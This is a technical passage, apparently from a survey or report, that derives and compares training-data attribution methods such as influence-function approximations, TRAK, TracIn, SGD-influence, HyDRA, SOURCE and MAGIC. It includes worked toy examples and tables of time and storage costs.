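LiSSA repeats its work for every test point, although H is the same each time. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, analyse H once and reuse the result. They start from a random vector v, compute Hv, H²v and so on, and make each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. This procedure, Arnoldi iteration, quickly finds the directions in which H has the largest curvature. They keep k of these directions, e₁ to e_k, with curvatures λ₁ to λ_k. The influence formula then becomes a short sum:

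(1/n) Σ (g_test · eⱼ)(gᵢ · eⱼ) / λⱼ

Inverting the Hessian now only requires dividing by k numbers. Schioppa and colleagues ran 200 iterations on random batches of 512 examples, or about 100,000 single-example Hessian products. Koh and Liang's settings need 50,000 for every test point, so Arnoldi iteration needs fewer products in total from the third test point onward. The method also never has to hold a full gradient in memory, because forward-mode differentiation gives each component gᵢ · eⱼ directly. Schioppa and colleagues report a speed-up of three to four orders of magnitude over LiSSA but the same costs in O-notation, so the saving is entirely in the constant factors. The k directions need O(kp) storage, or 120 gigabytes for 100 directions in a model with 300 million parameters.

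The method adds another approximation by dropping all directions except those with the largest curvature. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, the largest curvatures of H become the smallest in its inverse, so the method keeps the directions to which the exact formula gives the least weight. Suppose both gradients have a component of 1 in a direction with curvature 10 and in another with curvature 0.1. The exact sum is 0.1 + 10 = 10.1, but keeping only the higher-curvature direction gives 0.1.

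Schioppa and colleagues give two arguments for leaving out the flat directions anyway. An error along a flat direction barely changes the training loss, and estimates along flat directions are the noisiest, with a variance proportional to 1/λⱼ². The first argument is weaker, because a direction that is flat for the average training loss can still be steep for the loss at one test point. But if the estimate along a direction is mostly noise, leaving it out may well improve the total. They also tried to find the largest directions of H⁻¹ itself and got worse results.

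### Kronecker-factored curvature

Another approach keeps every direction but simplifies the matrix. A network layer with M inputs and P outputs has MP weights. On a single example, each entry of the gradient for these weights is one input multiplied by one output's gradient, so the M inputs and P output gradients determine all MP entries.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) uses this structure. It averages the products of pairs of inputs into an M × M matrix, and the products of pairs of output gradients into a P × P matrix. The Kronecker product of the two, in which every entry of one multiplies every entry of the other, serves as the layer's part of G. Inverting this large matrix only requires inverting the two small ones, which takes M³ + P³ time. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces the number of matrix entries from a trillion to two million, and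 the number of operations needed for inversion from about 10¹⁸ to about 2 × 10⁹.

K-FAC further approximates the curvature by assuming that the gradients of weights in different layers are uncorrelated, and that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC, the version that Grosse and colleagues use, partly corrects for the second assumption. K-FAC takes the curvature along each of the layer's MP principal directions to be a product of two numbers, one from each small matrix. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one from data (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*).

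More computation reduces LiSSA's error, but fitting EK-FAC on more data does not remove its structural error. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC's error is still much smaller on large models. But their proof assumes that EK-FAC finds the right principal directions and errs only in the curvature along them, which is doubtful given the two independence assumptions. ASTRA, a later method, reduces the structural error by using EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver, but the solver adds hundreds of updates per query.

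After the one-off fit, computing s_test for each test point takes only a few small matrix multiplications. Computing the n training gradients then takes most of the time, so the incremental time is still O(np). Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. They also left out the attention layers, so their scores omit any influence through those weights.

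### Stored projected gradients

The remaining cost comes from computing the same training gradients again for every test point. Gradient projection makes them small enough to keep. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, multiply each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it from p numbers to k. If φᵢ is the projected gradient of the model's output on example i, and Φ is the table of all n of them, the score is

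φ_testᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ qᵢ

as *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) sets it out. The weight qᵢ is larger when the model gives the example's correct label a lower probability. The k × k matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian, so inverting it takes k³ time instead of p³.

For ResNet-50 and ImageNet, the full gradients would take up as much space as the leave-one-out models, nearly 130 terabytes. With k = 4,096, the projected gradients take up 21 gigabytes. A new test point then needs one gradient, one projection and n inner products of length k. The inner products take about 5 billion multiplications, roughly 6,000 times fewer than with full gradients. Projection thus increases storage from zero to O(nk) and reduces incremental time from O(np) to O(nk), plus the work on the test point itself. But the engineer has to process the whole training set before the first query, and again if the model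 changes.

TRAK assumes that the model's output is linear in its parameters near the final model, and that randomly projecting each gradient down to k numbers preserves enough of it. For two unit-length gradients, the projection typically changes the inner product by about 1/√k, or 0.016 for k = 4,096. This error is small compared with the inner product of gradients from two nearly identical examples, but it can exceed the inner product for two loosely related ones.

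*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) quantifies this under its own assumptions about the model. Projection shrinks an example's influence on itself by a factor of order k/p, but the bound on its influence on an unrelated point shrinks only by √(k/p). If k is a hundredth of p, the example's influence on itself falls a hundredfold and the bound falls tenfold, so the self-influence becomes ten times smaller relative to the bound.

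This result favours a large k, but Park and colleagues found that accuracy rises with k to a point and then falls. They suggest that a smaller k also regularises, as damping does. The best k was larger when they averaged scores over more models. The full method includes this averaging and trains several models on random subsets of the data, which multiplies the storage by the number of models and brings back some of the computation of retraining.

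Projection requires a lot of computation for large models, because multiplying by a dense random matrix takes O(kp) operations per gradient. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two later systems that extend the approach. One of them, LoGRA, uses the same structure as K-FAC and projects a layer's inputs and output gradients separately before multiplying them. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, reducing each list to 64 numbers gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 products. This takes about 130,000 multiplications for each position in a text, while a dense projection of the layer's gradient takes 4 billion. The number of operations falls from O(kp) to O(√(kp)), but the projection can no longer mix the layer's weights arbitrarily.

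TrackStar adjusts the gradients using the optimiser's running averages of squared gradients, and adapts its approximation of the Hessian to the task. According to Kreer and colleagues, it can handle a model with 8 billion parameters and a full training set of 160 billion tokens. Its index of projected gradients takes up to 87 terabytes. At this scale, disk space becomes the main limit, the problem *LoRIF* addresses.

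### Sampling instead of inverting

Bayesian influence functions need neither the Hessian nor its inverse. Kreer and colleagues consider many parameter settings w near the trained ones, favouring those with a low total training loss and penalising distance from the trained parameters with a strength γ. They then measure how the losses on two examples vary together. In this report's sign convention, the influence is

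Cov(L(zᵢ; w), L(z_test; w))

If the settings that do better on example i also tend to do better on the test point, the covariance is positive and the example counts as helpful.

The covariance can replace the inverse Hessian because the settings spread out where the loss is flat and stay close together where it is steep. For a quadratic loss, their variance is the inverse of the damped Hessian, with γ as the damping. Kreer and colleagues prove that the damped influence function is then the leading term of the covariance, and that further terms reflect the curvature of the individual losses. In the three-number example with γ = 0, θ has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1/3, and the scores are +0.722, +0.389 and −0.944. Each score is 1/18 higher than the influence function's and slightly closer to leave-one-out influence, but it still measures the effect of a tiny change in weight rather than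 removal.

Kreer and colleagues draw the settings by taking gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back towards the trained parameters. At each draw, they record the loss on every training example and every query. For N draws and q queries, this takes O(N(n + q)p) time and O(N(n + q)) memory for the recorded losses. The method has no preparation phase, works for any differentiable network and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. Its added error comes from the sampling, which is known to be difficult for networks and may be biased. The user also has to choose γ and a second hyperparameter that controls how strongly the training loss counts, with no established way to choose either.

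EK-FAC takes O(nqp) time to score q queries, so in theory sampling is faster when there are more queries than draws. But Kreer and colleagues recommend sampling for few queries and EK-FAC for many. Constant factors explain the difference. Sampling needs a full pass through the network for every example at every draw. EK-FAC can compute each training gradient once and then score each query with an inner product, which is much faster than a pass over a long text.

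### Representer points

The representer point method splits a prediction into contributions from the training examples, without estimating what would happen if one were missing. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, derive it for a model whose output is linear in its parameters, θᵀx, and whose training loss includes an L2 penalty, the squared length of θ times a constant λ:

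(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ; θ) + λ‖θ‖²

At a stationary point the gradient is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on example i is ℓᵢ′xᵢ, where ℓᵢ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output. So (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ′xᵢ + 2λθ = 0, and solving for θ gives

θ = Σ αᵢxᵢ, where αᵢ = −ℓᵢ′ / (2λn)

The prediction at the test point is therefore Σ αᵢ xᵢᵀx_test. Each term, called a representer value, is a training example's weight times its similarity to the test point. Hammoudeh and Lowd print the penalty without the square, but their solution for θ requires the square, because the gradient of the unsquared length isn't proportional to θ.

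The derivation assumes a differentiable loss, a linear output, the L2 penalty and parameters at a stationary point. Yeh and colleagues prove the result for any stationary point, although Hammoudeh and Lowd also list convexity as an assumption.

For the three numbers, every x is 1. With λ = 0.1, training gives θ = 2.5 and the representer values are −2.5 for the 1, −0.833 for the 2 and +5.833 for the 6, which add up to 2.5. The 6 has the largest positive value because it pushes the prediction up. The test point is 2, so pushing the prediction up increases the error, and the ranking is the reverse of the leave-one-out influence ranking. The sizes of the values depend heavily on the penalty. With λ = 0.01, θ rises only to 2.94, but the values become −32.4, −15.7 and +51.0. Representer values are useful for comparing examples within one model, but they don't measure how far the prediction would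 move if an example were missing.

To apply the method to a network, Yeh and colleagues treat all the layers before the last as fixed and use their output as x. Ordinary training rarely brings the last layer close enough to a stationary point, so they continue training that layer alone, with the penalty, until it converges. If the original training had no penalty, they fit the last layer to the network's own outputs instead of the labels. On an image classifier, the whole procedure took less than a minute, and the summed representer values correlated with the network's outputs at almost 1. This confirms that the values add up to the prediction, but it doesn't show that they identify the examples responsible for it.

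Hammoudeh and Lowd give the full and incremental time as O(n), with no storage. As with retraining methods, this counts a forward pass as one step, regardless of the network's size. Storing the training images' features avoids repeating the forward passes for each test point, but for ResNet-50, with 2,048 features per image, the ImageNet training set would need about 10 gigabytes. The method is fast because it ignores every layer but the last, so, like Feldman and Zhang's last-layer retraining, it misses a training example's effect on the earlier layers.

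## Derived costs and assumptions of methods that follow the training run

Methods that follow the training run need parameters saved during training and a formula that matches the optimiser, but they do not require convexity or stationarity. Many published models come without these saved parameters. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a developer releases only the final parameters, outside engineers can apply these methods only to further training that they run themselves.

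In this section, the three-number model starts at θ = 0 and makes one pass through the data with a learning rate of 0.1, using one example per step in the order 1, 2, 6. The pass ends at θ = 0.861, well short of the fully trained value of 3.

### Deriving TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which divides the fall in test loss among the training examples. Below, θ_t is the parameters before step t, η_t is the learning rate, b is the number of examples in a batch, and gᵢ(θ_t) and g_test(θ_t) are the training and test gradients at those parameters.

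1. The total fall in test loss is L(z_test; θ₀) − L(z_test; θ_T). It equals the sum of the falls at each step, because all the intermediate losses cancel.
2. If each step uses one example, credit the step's fall to that example. Garima and colleagues call this the idealised version, and its scores add up exactly to the total fall.
3. A batch of several examples has only one fall to share. To split it, approximate the fall by a straight line, −g_test(θ_t) · (θ_{t+1} − θ_t). This requires a differentiable loss and small steps.
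4. Under plain SGD, the parameter change θ_{t+1} − θ_t is −η_t times the average of the batch's gradients. This line assumes gradient descent without momentum.
5. Substituting this into the straight-line estimate gives one term for each example in the batch. Add up example i's terms over all the steps that used it.

TracIn(i) = Σ (η_t/b) g_test(θ_t) · gᵢ(θ_t), over the steps t that use example i

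A training example scores positively when its gradient points the same way as the test gradient, because a step that lowers that example's loss then also lowers the test loss.

| Example | θ before | θ after | Training gradient | Test gradient | TracIn | Actual fall in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −1 | −2 | 0.20 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.29 | −1.9 | −1.9 | 0.36 | 0.343 |
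| 6 | 0.29 | 0.861 | −5.71 | −1.71 | 0.98 | 0.813 |

The TracIn scores add up to 1.54, but the test loss fell by only 1.35, because the straight-line approximation leaves out the flattening of the loss as θ approaches 2. The error is largest for the 6, which caused the largest step. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between estimated and actual changes in test loss at each step, so the approximation can be good in practice.

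The sum in line 1 is correct for convex and non-convex losses, and for a run stopped halfway, because the derivation does not depend on what the run converges to or whether it has converged. TracIn also needs no Hessian. Each step has its own term, so TracIn can show when in training an example had its effect.

The assumption about the optimiser is harder to meet. With momentum, each step follows a running sum of past gradients, which is multiplied by a constant, often 0.9, before each new gradient is added. At 0.9, a gradient eventually moves the parameters 10 times as far as it would without momentum (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), but only a tenth of that movement happens in its own step. Most of a step's fall in test loss is therefore due to earlier examples. If gradients change slowly, TracIn's ranking may still hold, because every score is too small by about the same factor. AdamW also rescales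 each parameter's update separately, which can change the ranking. Garima and colleagues say the formula should change to match the optimiser, and Deng and colleagues have derived such a correction, AdamW-influence, for a related method.

### Why the 6 scores highest

TracIn gives the 6 the highest score, although leaving it out of full training would lower the test loss by 0.375. Both results are correct, because TracIn scores the 6 on its effect during the run, while leave-one-out influence compares the finished models with and without it. During this pass, θ is always below the test value of 2, so every example that pulls it upwards helps, and the 6 pulls hardest. Full training continues until the 6 has pulled θ too high, to 3.

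Training for longer changes the sign of the 6's score but doesn't make the two measures agree. From the fifth pass onward, θ is above 2 when the 6 comes up, so each use of the 6 raises the test loss. Its total score turns negative in the 14th pass and eventually falls by about 0.27 with every further pass. The scores of the 1 and the 2 keep rising, because near the minimum the individual gradients roughly cancel but are not zero. Leave-one-out influence settles once the model converges, while TracIn scores can keep growing. This matters less for a network that fits nearly every training example, because its individual gradients shrink towards zero.

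TracIn also credits every copy of a duplicated example that lowered the test loss, while the leave-one-out influence of each copy may be close to zero. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage of TracIn, but an engineer deciding whether to delete one example needs its leave-one-out influence.

### Using checkpoints instead of every step

TracIn scores depend on the order of the data. If the pass ran in the order 6, 2, 1, the 6 would score 1.2 and the 1 would score 0.03. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that two identical examples can get scores that differ by several orders of magnitude because they fell into different batches.

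The checkpoint version, TracInCP, largely removes this dependence and needs far fewer saved states. It evaluates every training example at each of C checkpoints:

TracInCP(i) = Σ η_c g_test(θ_c) · gᵢ(θ_c), over the checkpoints c

The derivation assumes that, between checkpoints, training uses each example once and keeps the learning rate constant. It also replaces the gradients at the step that used an example with those at the next checkpoint. With one checkpoint at the end of the three-number pass, the scores are 0.02, 0.13 and 0.59. The order is the same as before, but the score for the number 1 is more than nine-tenths lower, because θ is 0.861 by then and the model has almost fitted that number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists using selected checkpoints as a possible source of error.

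Garima and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because the loss fluctuates too much early in training and the gradients are too small to add much after convergence. In their digit experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched full TracIn better than the last checkpoint did. The choice of checkpoint can also affect which examples stand out. When they used an image classifier to look for mislabelled photographs, they found more deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more trucks with the 150th.

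TracIn computes one training gradient each time the run uses an example, which takes O(bpT) time. Hammoudeh and Lowd list the worst case, O(npT), in which every step uses the whole dataset. Each new test point needs the same work, so the incremental time equals the full time. Working memory is O(n + p), and saving the parameters at every step takes O(pT) storage. TracInCP takes O(npC) time and O(pC) storage.

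Garima and colleagues applied TracInCP to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 90 passes, using three checkpoints that take up about 300 megabytes. With batches of 1,000 images, full TracIn would need about 115,000 saved states, or 11.5 terabytes, and 90 gradients per image instead of three. Hammoudeh and Lowd say that TracInCP is generally slower than TracIn in practice, but by their formulas it is slower only if there are more checkpoints than passes through the data, which can easily happen with a language model trained for a single pass.

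Two shortcuts reduce the time further. The first uses only the last layer and compares its inputs and output gradients separately. For ResNet-50's last layer, with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about 3,000 multiplications instead of 2 million. Like representer points, it misses any effect on the earlier layers. The second shortcut projects each gradient to k numbers, joins the results from all the checkpoints into one vector per example, and stores the vectors. A new test point then needs C gradients and a nearest-neighbour search, and storage rises to O(nkC).

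### Following a missing example: TSLOO and SGD-influence

In *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) compare the real training run with an imaginary one. The imaginary run starts from the same parameters and uses the same batches in the same order, but leaves out one example. If it leaves out example i at step s only, the resulting change in test loss is the trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence:

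TSLOO(i, s) = L(z_test; θ′_T) − L(z_test; θ_T)

Here θ′_T denotes the final parameters of the imaginary run. Measuring this directly requires repeating the run from step s for every example. SGD-influence estimates it from the original run.

1. The two runs are identical up to step s. Leaving out the example's share of that step creates a gap between them of δ = (η_s/b) gᵢ(θ_s).
2. At each later step t, both runs use the same batch, but at slightly different parameters. Their gradients therefore differ by about H_tδ, where H_t is the Hessian of the loss on that batch.
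3. Each step thus changes the gap from δ to (I − η_tH_t)δ.
4. Multiplying the final gap by the test gradient gives the estimated change in test loss.

SGD-influence = g_test(θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) (η_s/b) gᵢ(θ_s)

If training uses the example several times, the engineer adds up the result for each use.

The factors in brackets describe how later training steps change the gap between the two runs. Later steps shrink the gap in directions where the loss curves upward, faster where it curves more sharply, and widen it where the loss curves downward. In the three-number model, the curvature is 1, so every later step multiplies the gap by 0.9.

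| Left out | Shift in final θ | SGD-influence | TSLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.081 | +0.092 | +0.096 |
| 2 | −0.171 | +0.195 | +0.209 |
| 6 | −0.571 | +0.650 | +0.813 |

The shifts are exact because the loss is quadratic. The scores have errors because step 4 treats the test loss as a straight line. Even with an example left out, the 6 is the most helpful because the run is so short. Its leave-one-out influence of −0.375 applies only to full training.

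To score all the training examples at once, Hara and colleagues run the calculation backwards. They start with the test gradient at the final parameters and multiply it by one bracket per step. At each step, they take the inner product of the resulting vector with the gradients of that step's batch. This requires one Hessian-vector product per step and O(bpT) time. It needs no inverse Hessian or damping, but every test point needs its own backward sweep, and storing the parameters from all T steps takes O(pT) space. Bae and colleagues note that earlier work on large models therefore followed only the last pass through the data, which leaves out whatever the model learned before it.

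SGD-influence doesn't assume a convex loss, although Hammoudeh and Lowd write that it does. Hara and colleagues explicitly say that it doesn't, and their derivation needs only second derivatives. But their bound on the error in the parameters does depend on convexity. It is fixed for strongly convex losses and can grow exponentially with √T for non-convex ones. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) prove a bound that doesn't grow with T, but only for learning rates that shrink as runs get longer and under further simplifying assumptions.

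### HyDRA

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *HYDRA*, carry the same effect forwards. For each training example, they keep a vector hᵢ, called a hypergradient, which records how fast the current parameters would change if the example had slightly more weight. It starts at zero. For gradient descent on the whole dataset, with weight decay of strength λ, differentiating one step gives

hᵢ ← hᵢ − η_t (H_t hᵢ + λhᵢ + gᵢ(θ_t))

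The first term in the brackets carries the example's earlier effects through the curvature, the second comes from weight decay, and the third is the example's new contribution. With batches, the third term becomes (n/b) gᵢ(θ_t) when the batch contains the example and zero otherwise. Removing the example changes its weight by −1/n, so its influence at the end of the run is −(1/n) g_test(θ_T) · hᵢ. Momentum requires only a second vector per example, to track how the running sum of gradients would change.

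SGD-influence carries one vector per test point backward through the run, while HyDRA carries one per training example forward. To score all n training examples, full HyDRA therefore needs about nT Hessian-vector products, compared with T per test point for SGD-influence. HyDRA is faster than SGD-influence only if there are more test points than training examples, or if the engineer wants to follow just a few suspicious examples.

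Hammoudeh and Lowd give HyDRA's full time as O(npT), the same as TracIn's worst case. Its incremental time is much lower, at O(np), because a new test point needs only one gradient and n inner products. Updating all the hypergradients together takes O(np) working memory, and keeping them takes O(np) storage, as much as storing every leave-one-out model. Processing one training example at a time reduces working memory to O(p), but requires replaying the run for each example from saved parameters, which take O(pT) storage.

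Chen and colleagues speed up HyDRA by setting the Hessians to zero, which made it 971 times faster in one experiment. They prove a bound on the resulting error that is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay. When λ is 0.0005, the bound is at least 2,000 × L × M, where L limits how fast the training gradient can change and M limits the size of the hypergradient. Unless L is tiny, the bound allows an error far larger than the hypergradient. Their experiments are better evidence for the approximation, since the simplified scores correlated highly with the full ones.

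In the three-number pass, the simplified scores are 0.114, 0.216 and 0.650. They are close to the SGD-influence scores because the simplified method ignores at most two later steps. The error grows with the length of the run. After 44 more steps, the true effect of leaving an example out of one step would have shrunk to about a hundredth of its original size, but the simplified method would still use the full shift.

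Without Hessians or weight decay, the formula is almost the same as TracIn's:

HyDRA(i) ≈ Σ (η_t/b) g_test(θ_T) · gᵢ(θ_t)

TracIn(i) = Σ (η_t/b) g_test(θ_t) · gᵢ(θ_t)

The only difference is that HyDRA uses the test gradient at the end of training, while TracIn uses the one at each step. Because HyDRA's test gradient never changes, the engineer can add up the training gradients before knowing the test point, so the incremental time is lower. But if the final model predicts the test point almost perfectly, the test gradient is close to zero and so is every HyDRA score. TracIn still credits the examples from which the model learned this prediction earlier in training.

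### SOURCE

Saving the parameters at every step is impractical for a large model. SOURCE, from Bae and colleagues, divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and the average training gradients as constant within each one. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adds that SOURCE treats them as independent of each other. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints instead of the parameters from all T steps.

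This assumption turns the long product into a short formula. Take a segment of τ steps with a constant learning rate η, Hessian H and example gradient gᵢ. On average, leaving the example out of one step creates a gap of (η/n)gᵢ, and each later step multiplies the gap by (I − ηH). Adding up the gaps from all τ steps gives a geometric series, and their total at the end of the segment is

(1/n) [I − (I − ηH)^τ] H⁻¹ gᵢ

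Without the term in square brackets, this is the parameter shift that influence functions predict. The bracketed term accounts for the limited length of training. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, it makes no noticeable difference in a direction with curvature 1. In a direction with curvature 0.001, an influence function multiplies the gradient by 1,000, but SOURCE multiplies it by only 95, because the run was too short to move that far. Adding damping of 0.01 to the influence function has a similar effect, but SOURCE calculates its correction from the learning rate and the number of steps, so the engineer doesn't have to guess a constant. As the curvature goes to zero, the SOURCE multiplier approaches ητ, which is 100 here, so it stays finite even in a perfectly flat direction.

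SOURCE carries the gap from one segment to the end of the run by multiplying it by (I − ηH)^τ for each later segment. If the segments match the stages of training, this lets it follow an example's effect from the first stage through the later ones. It cannot distinguish between early and late examples within a segment.

Bae and colleagues approximate each Hessian with EK-FAC. The method fits an approximation and computes the training gradients at each of C checkpoints, so it takes roughly C times as long as EK-FAC on the final model, or O(npC) for each test point. It needs O(pC) storage for the checkpoints, plus space for the EK-FAC matrices.

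### Data value embeddings

SGD-influence repeats its backward sweep for each test point, although only the test gradient differs. Wang and colleagues move everything else into a vector they call a data value embedding:

Embedding(i, s) = (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) η_s gᵢ(θ_s)

The learning rate here multiplies the sum of a batch's gradients, so the formula has no 1/b factor. Each embedding is the change in the final parameters caused by leaving example i out of step s. For the three numbers, the embeddings are −0.081, −0.171 and −0.571. Scoring a new test point requires computing its gradient at the final parameters and taking the inner product of that gradient with each embedding.

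HyDRA also prepares a vector for each example in advance. Wang and colleagues calculate theirs much more cheaply by approximating each batch's Hessian with a sum over its examples, in which each example contributes the products of all pairs of entries in its gradient. The embeddings then follow from a recursion that starts at the last step:

Embedding(i, s) = η_s gᵢ(θ_s) − η_s Σ (gⱼ(θ_t) · gᵢ(θ_s)) Embedding(j, t)

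The sum runs over every example j in every later step t. Later examples with similar gradients reduce an early example's influence. Wang and colleagues give the case of a text about quantum computing, which matters less to the final model if many similar texts follow it. A single matrix, updated at each step in one backward sweep through the run, can hold the whole sum, so the engineer doesn't have to compare every pair of examples.

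Wang and colleagues call their approximation Gauss-Newton, but it differs from the Gauss-Newton matrix in the previous section. They intend it for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, and it can fail badly with other losses. When the three-number model trains on the 6, the true curvature is 1, but the approximation uses the squared gradient, which is 32.6. The factor for that step becomes −2.26 instead of 0.9, which would reverse the sign of the 2's score and make the 2 look harmful.

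Without compression, the method must store a gradient of p numbers for each example at each step, or O(bpT) in total. Wang and colleagues avoid this by splitting each gradient into its inputs and output gradients, which training already computes, so that the method can project them. Using k numbers per gradient reduces both storage and incremental time to O(bkT), excluding the time to compute the test gradient. The matrix in the recursion has k² entries, so preparation takes about bk²T operations on top of collecting the gradients. As with TRAK, the savings come from projection, which adds error.

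Because each use of an example has its own embedding, the method can show how influence depends on timing. Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 410 million parameters on 1% of the Pile, a large text dataset. Average influence on the final loss was high at the start, for less than 4% of training, then stayed low for a long time and rose again towards the end.

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid approximating the curvature at all. They treat training as one long calculation that turns a list of example weights into a test loss, and compute the exact derivative of that loss with respect to every weight. The training state includes the parameters and anything else the optimiser remembers, such as Adam's running averages, so the derivative accounts for the real optimiser. The algorithm, called REPLAY, works backwards:

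1. Compute the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final state.
2. Load the state and batch from the step before.
3. Differentiate that training step to find how much each example in the batch affected the test loss through it, and add the results to the examples' scores.
4. Differentiate the same step with respect to its starting state, which gives the gradient needed for the step before.
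5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the start of training.

For plain SGD, SGD-influence with exact Hessians gives the same derivative as MAGIC, so MAGIC would give the same scores for the three-number pass, including 0.650 for the 6, although the 6's TSLOO is 0.813. The derivative is exact, but predicting a removal from it requires the same linear extrapolation as an influence function. Ilyas and Engstrom find that this works very well when they remove a small part of the data and less well when they remove more.

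The backward pass needs the training states in reverse order. An engineer can save all of them or save a few and recompute the rest. For a run of T steps, REPLAY keeps about log T states and takes T + T log T training steps. Quirke and colleagues' alternative keeps about √T states and needs only O(T) steps. For example, it can save every 100th state of a 10,000-step run, then rebuild each stretch of 100 steps when the backward pass reaches it. The table shows approximate figures for a model with a billion parameters trained with Adam. Each state takes up 12 gigabytes, because Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter.

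| Strategy | States kept at once | Space | Training steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 10,000 | 120 TB | 0 |
| Save every 100th state | 200 | 2.4 TB | 10,000 |
| REPLAY, with logarithms to base 2 | 14 | 170 GB | 133,000 |

Recomputing a state works only if the second run matches the first, so the engineer has to fix the starting parameters, the batch order and every other random choice. MAGIC's estimates therefore apply to one particular model rather than to the average result of training on the same data. Ilyas and Engstrom consider this an advantage for anyone investigating a specific model. An engineer who wants the average can repeat the calculation with several random seeds.

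Training also has to be smooth, meaning a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Adam, for instance, divides by the square root of an average squared gradient, and the slope of a square root becomes infinite at zero. Adding a small constant under the root limits the slope, but Quirke and colleagues describe the constant as a sensitive setting. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training can also be enough to make the rest of the run smooth. MAGIC can then start from the resulting parameters, but it can't measure the influence of the data used in those first steps.

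MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test point, which Ilyas and Engstrom put at three to five times the compute of training the model. One pass scores every training example, so MAGIC is fast for a single test point, but its incremental time is as high as its full time. For a fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples, leave-one-out retraining takes 1,001 runs regardless of the number of test points, so it would start to use less compute than MAGIC somewhere between 200 and 335 test points.

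One backward pass is enough to compute each example's influence on the average loss over a test set, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) extends this idea by using a small number of combined passes to estimate separate scores for many test points.

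## The derived costs side by side, with a worked budget

The first seven rows of this table follow the comparison in Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey. The last two use formulas from *LoRIF* for projected gradients and from Ilyas and Engstrom for MAGIC. K is the number of Downsampling models, and k is the number of values in each gradient after projection.

| Method | Full time | Incremental time | Working memory | Storage | Assumptions | Uses the Hessian? |
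|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | O(nT) | O(n) | O(n + p) | O(np) | None | No |
| Downsampling | O(KT) | O(K) | O(n + p) | O(Kp) | Subset models resemble the full model | No |
| Data Shapley | O(2ⁿT) | O(2ⁿ) | O(n + p) | O(2ⁿp) | None | No |
| Influence functions | O(np) | O(np) | O(n + p) | None | Differentiable, convex, stationary | Yes |
| Representer points | O(n) | O(n) | O(n + p) | None | Differentiable loss, stationary, linear model, convex (listed but not needed) | No |
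| TracIn | O(npT) | O(npT) | O(n + p) | O(pT) | Differentiable, specific optimiser | No |
| HyDRA | O(npT) | O(np) | O(np) | O(pT + np) | Differentiable, specific optimiser | Full version only |
| Projected-gradient influence functions | O(np + nk² + k³), plus projection | O(p + nk), plus projection | O(n + p + k²) | O(nk) | Differentiable, output linear near the final parameters | Approximates it from gradients |
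| MAGIC | O(T log T) | O(T log T) | O(n + p) | O(p log T) | Differentiable, smooth, exactly repeatable training | Yes, through Hessian-vector products |

### Why the time entries are not comparable

The worked budget uses a network with 10 million parameters, trained on 50,000 examples for 20 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 500, which takes T = 2,000 steps. These sizes match the ResNet-9 image classifier that Chen and colleagues trained for their 2026 paper on combining MAGIC queries.

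With these numbers, leave-one-out retraining takes about 330,000 times as much computation as influence functions for the first test point. Retraining looks 5,000 times faster in the table, where its cost is nT = 10⁸ and the cost of influence functions is np = 5 × 10¹¹. This is because a whole training step on 500 examples is counted as one operation, while every parameter is counted for gradient methods.

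Even for gradient methods, p is only a rough guide to the amount of computation, because a convolutional layer reuses its weights at every position in the image, while a fully connected layer uses each weight once per example. The layer sizes that Chen and colleagues list imply that one forward pass through ResNet-9 takes about 590 million multiplications. A gradient takes about three times as many, or 1.8 billion, nearly 180 for each parameter.

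TracIn's entry is a worst case in which every training step uses the whole dataset. That would require 50,000 × 2,000 = 100 million training gradients per test point. With batches of 500, the run uses each example only 20 times, so TracIn needs 50,000 × 20 = 1 million.

The table lists both versions of HyDRA as O(npT), but they need very different amounts of computation. At every step, the full version multiplies each example's vector by the batch's Hessian, which takes about as long as computing the batch's gradient twice. For 50,000 examples over 2,000 steps, this is equivalent to computing about 10¹¹ single-example gradients, twice as much work as leave-one-out retraining. This ratio is the same for any number of tracked examples, so the full version is always slower than the retraining it approximates. The fast version sets the Hessian to zero and needs only 1 million gradients.

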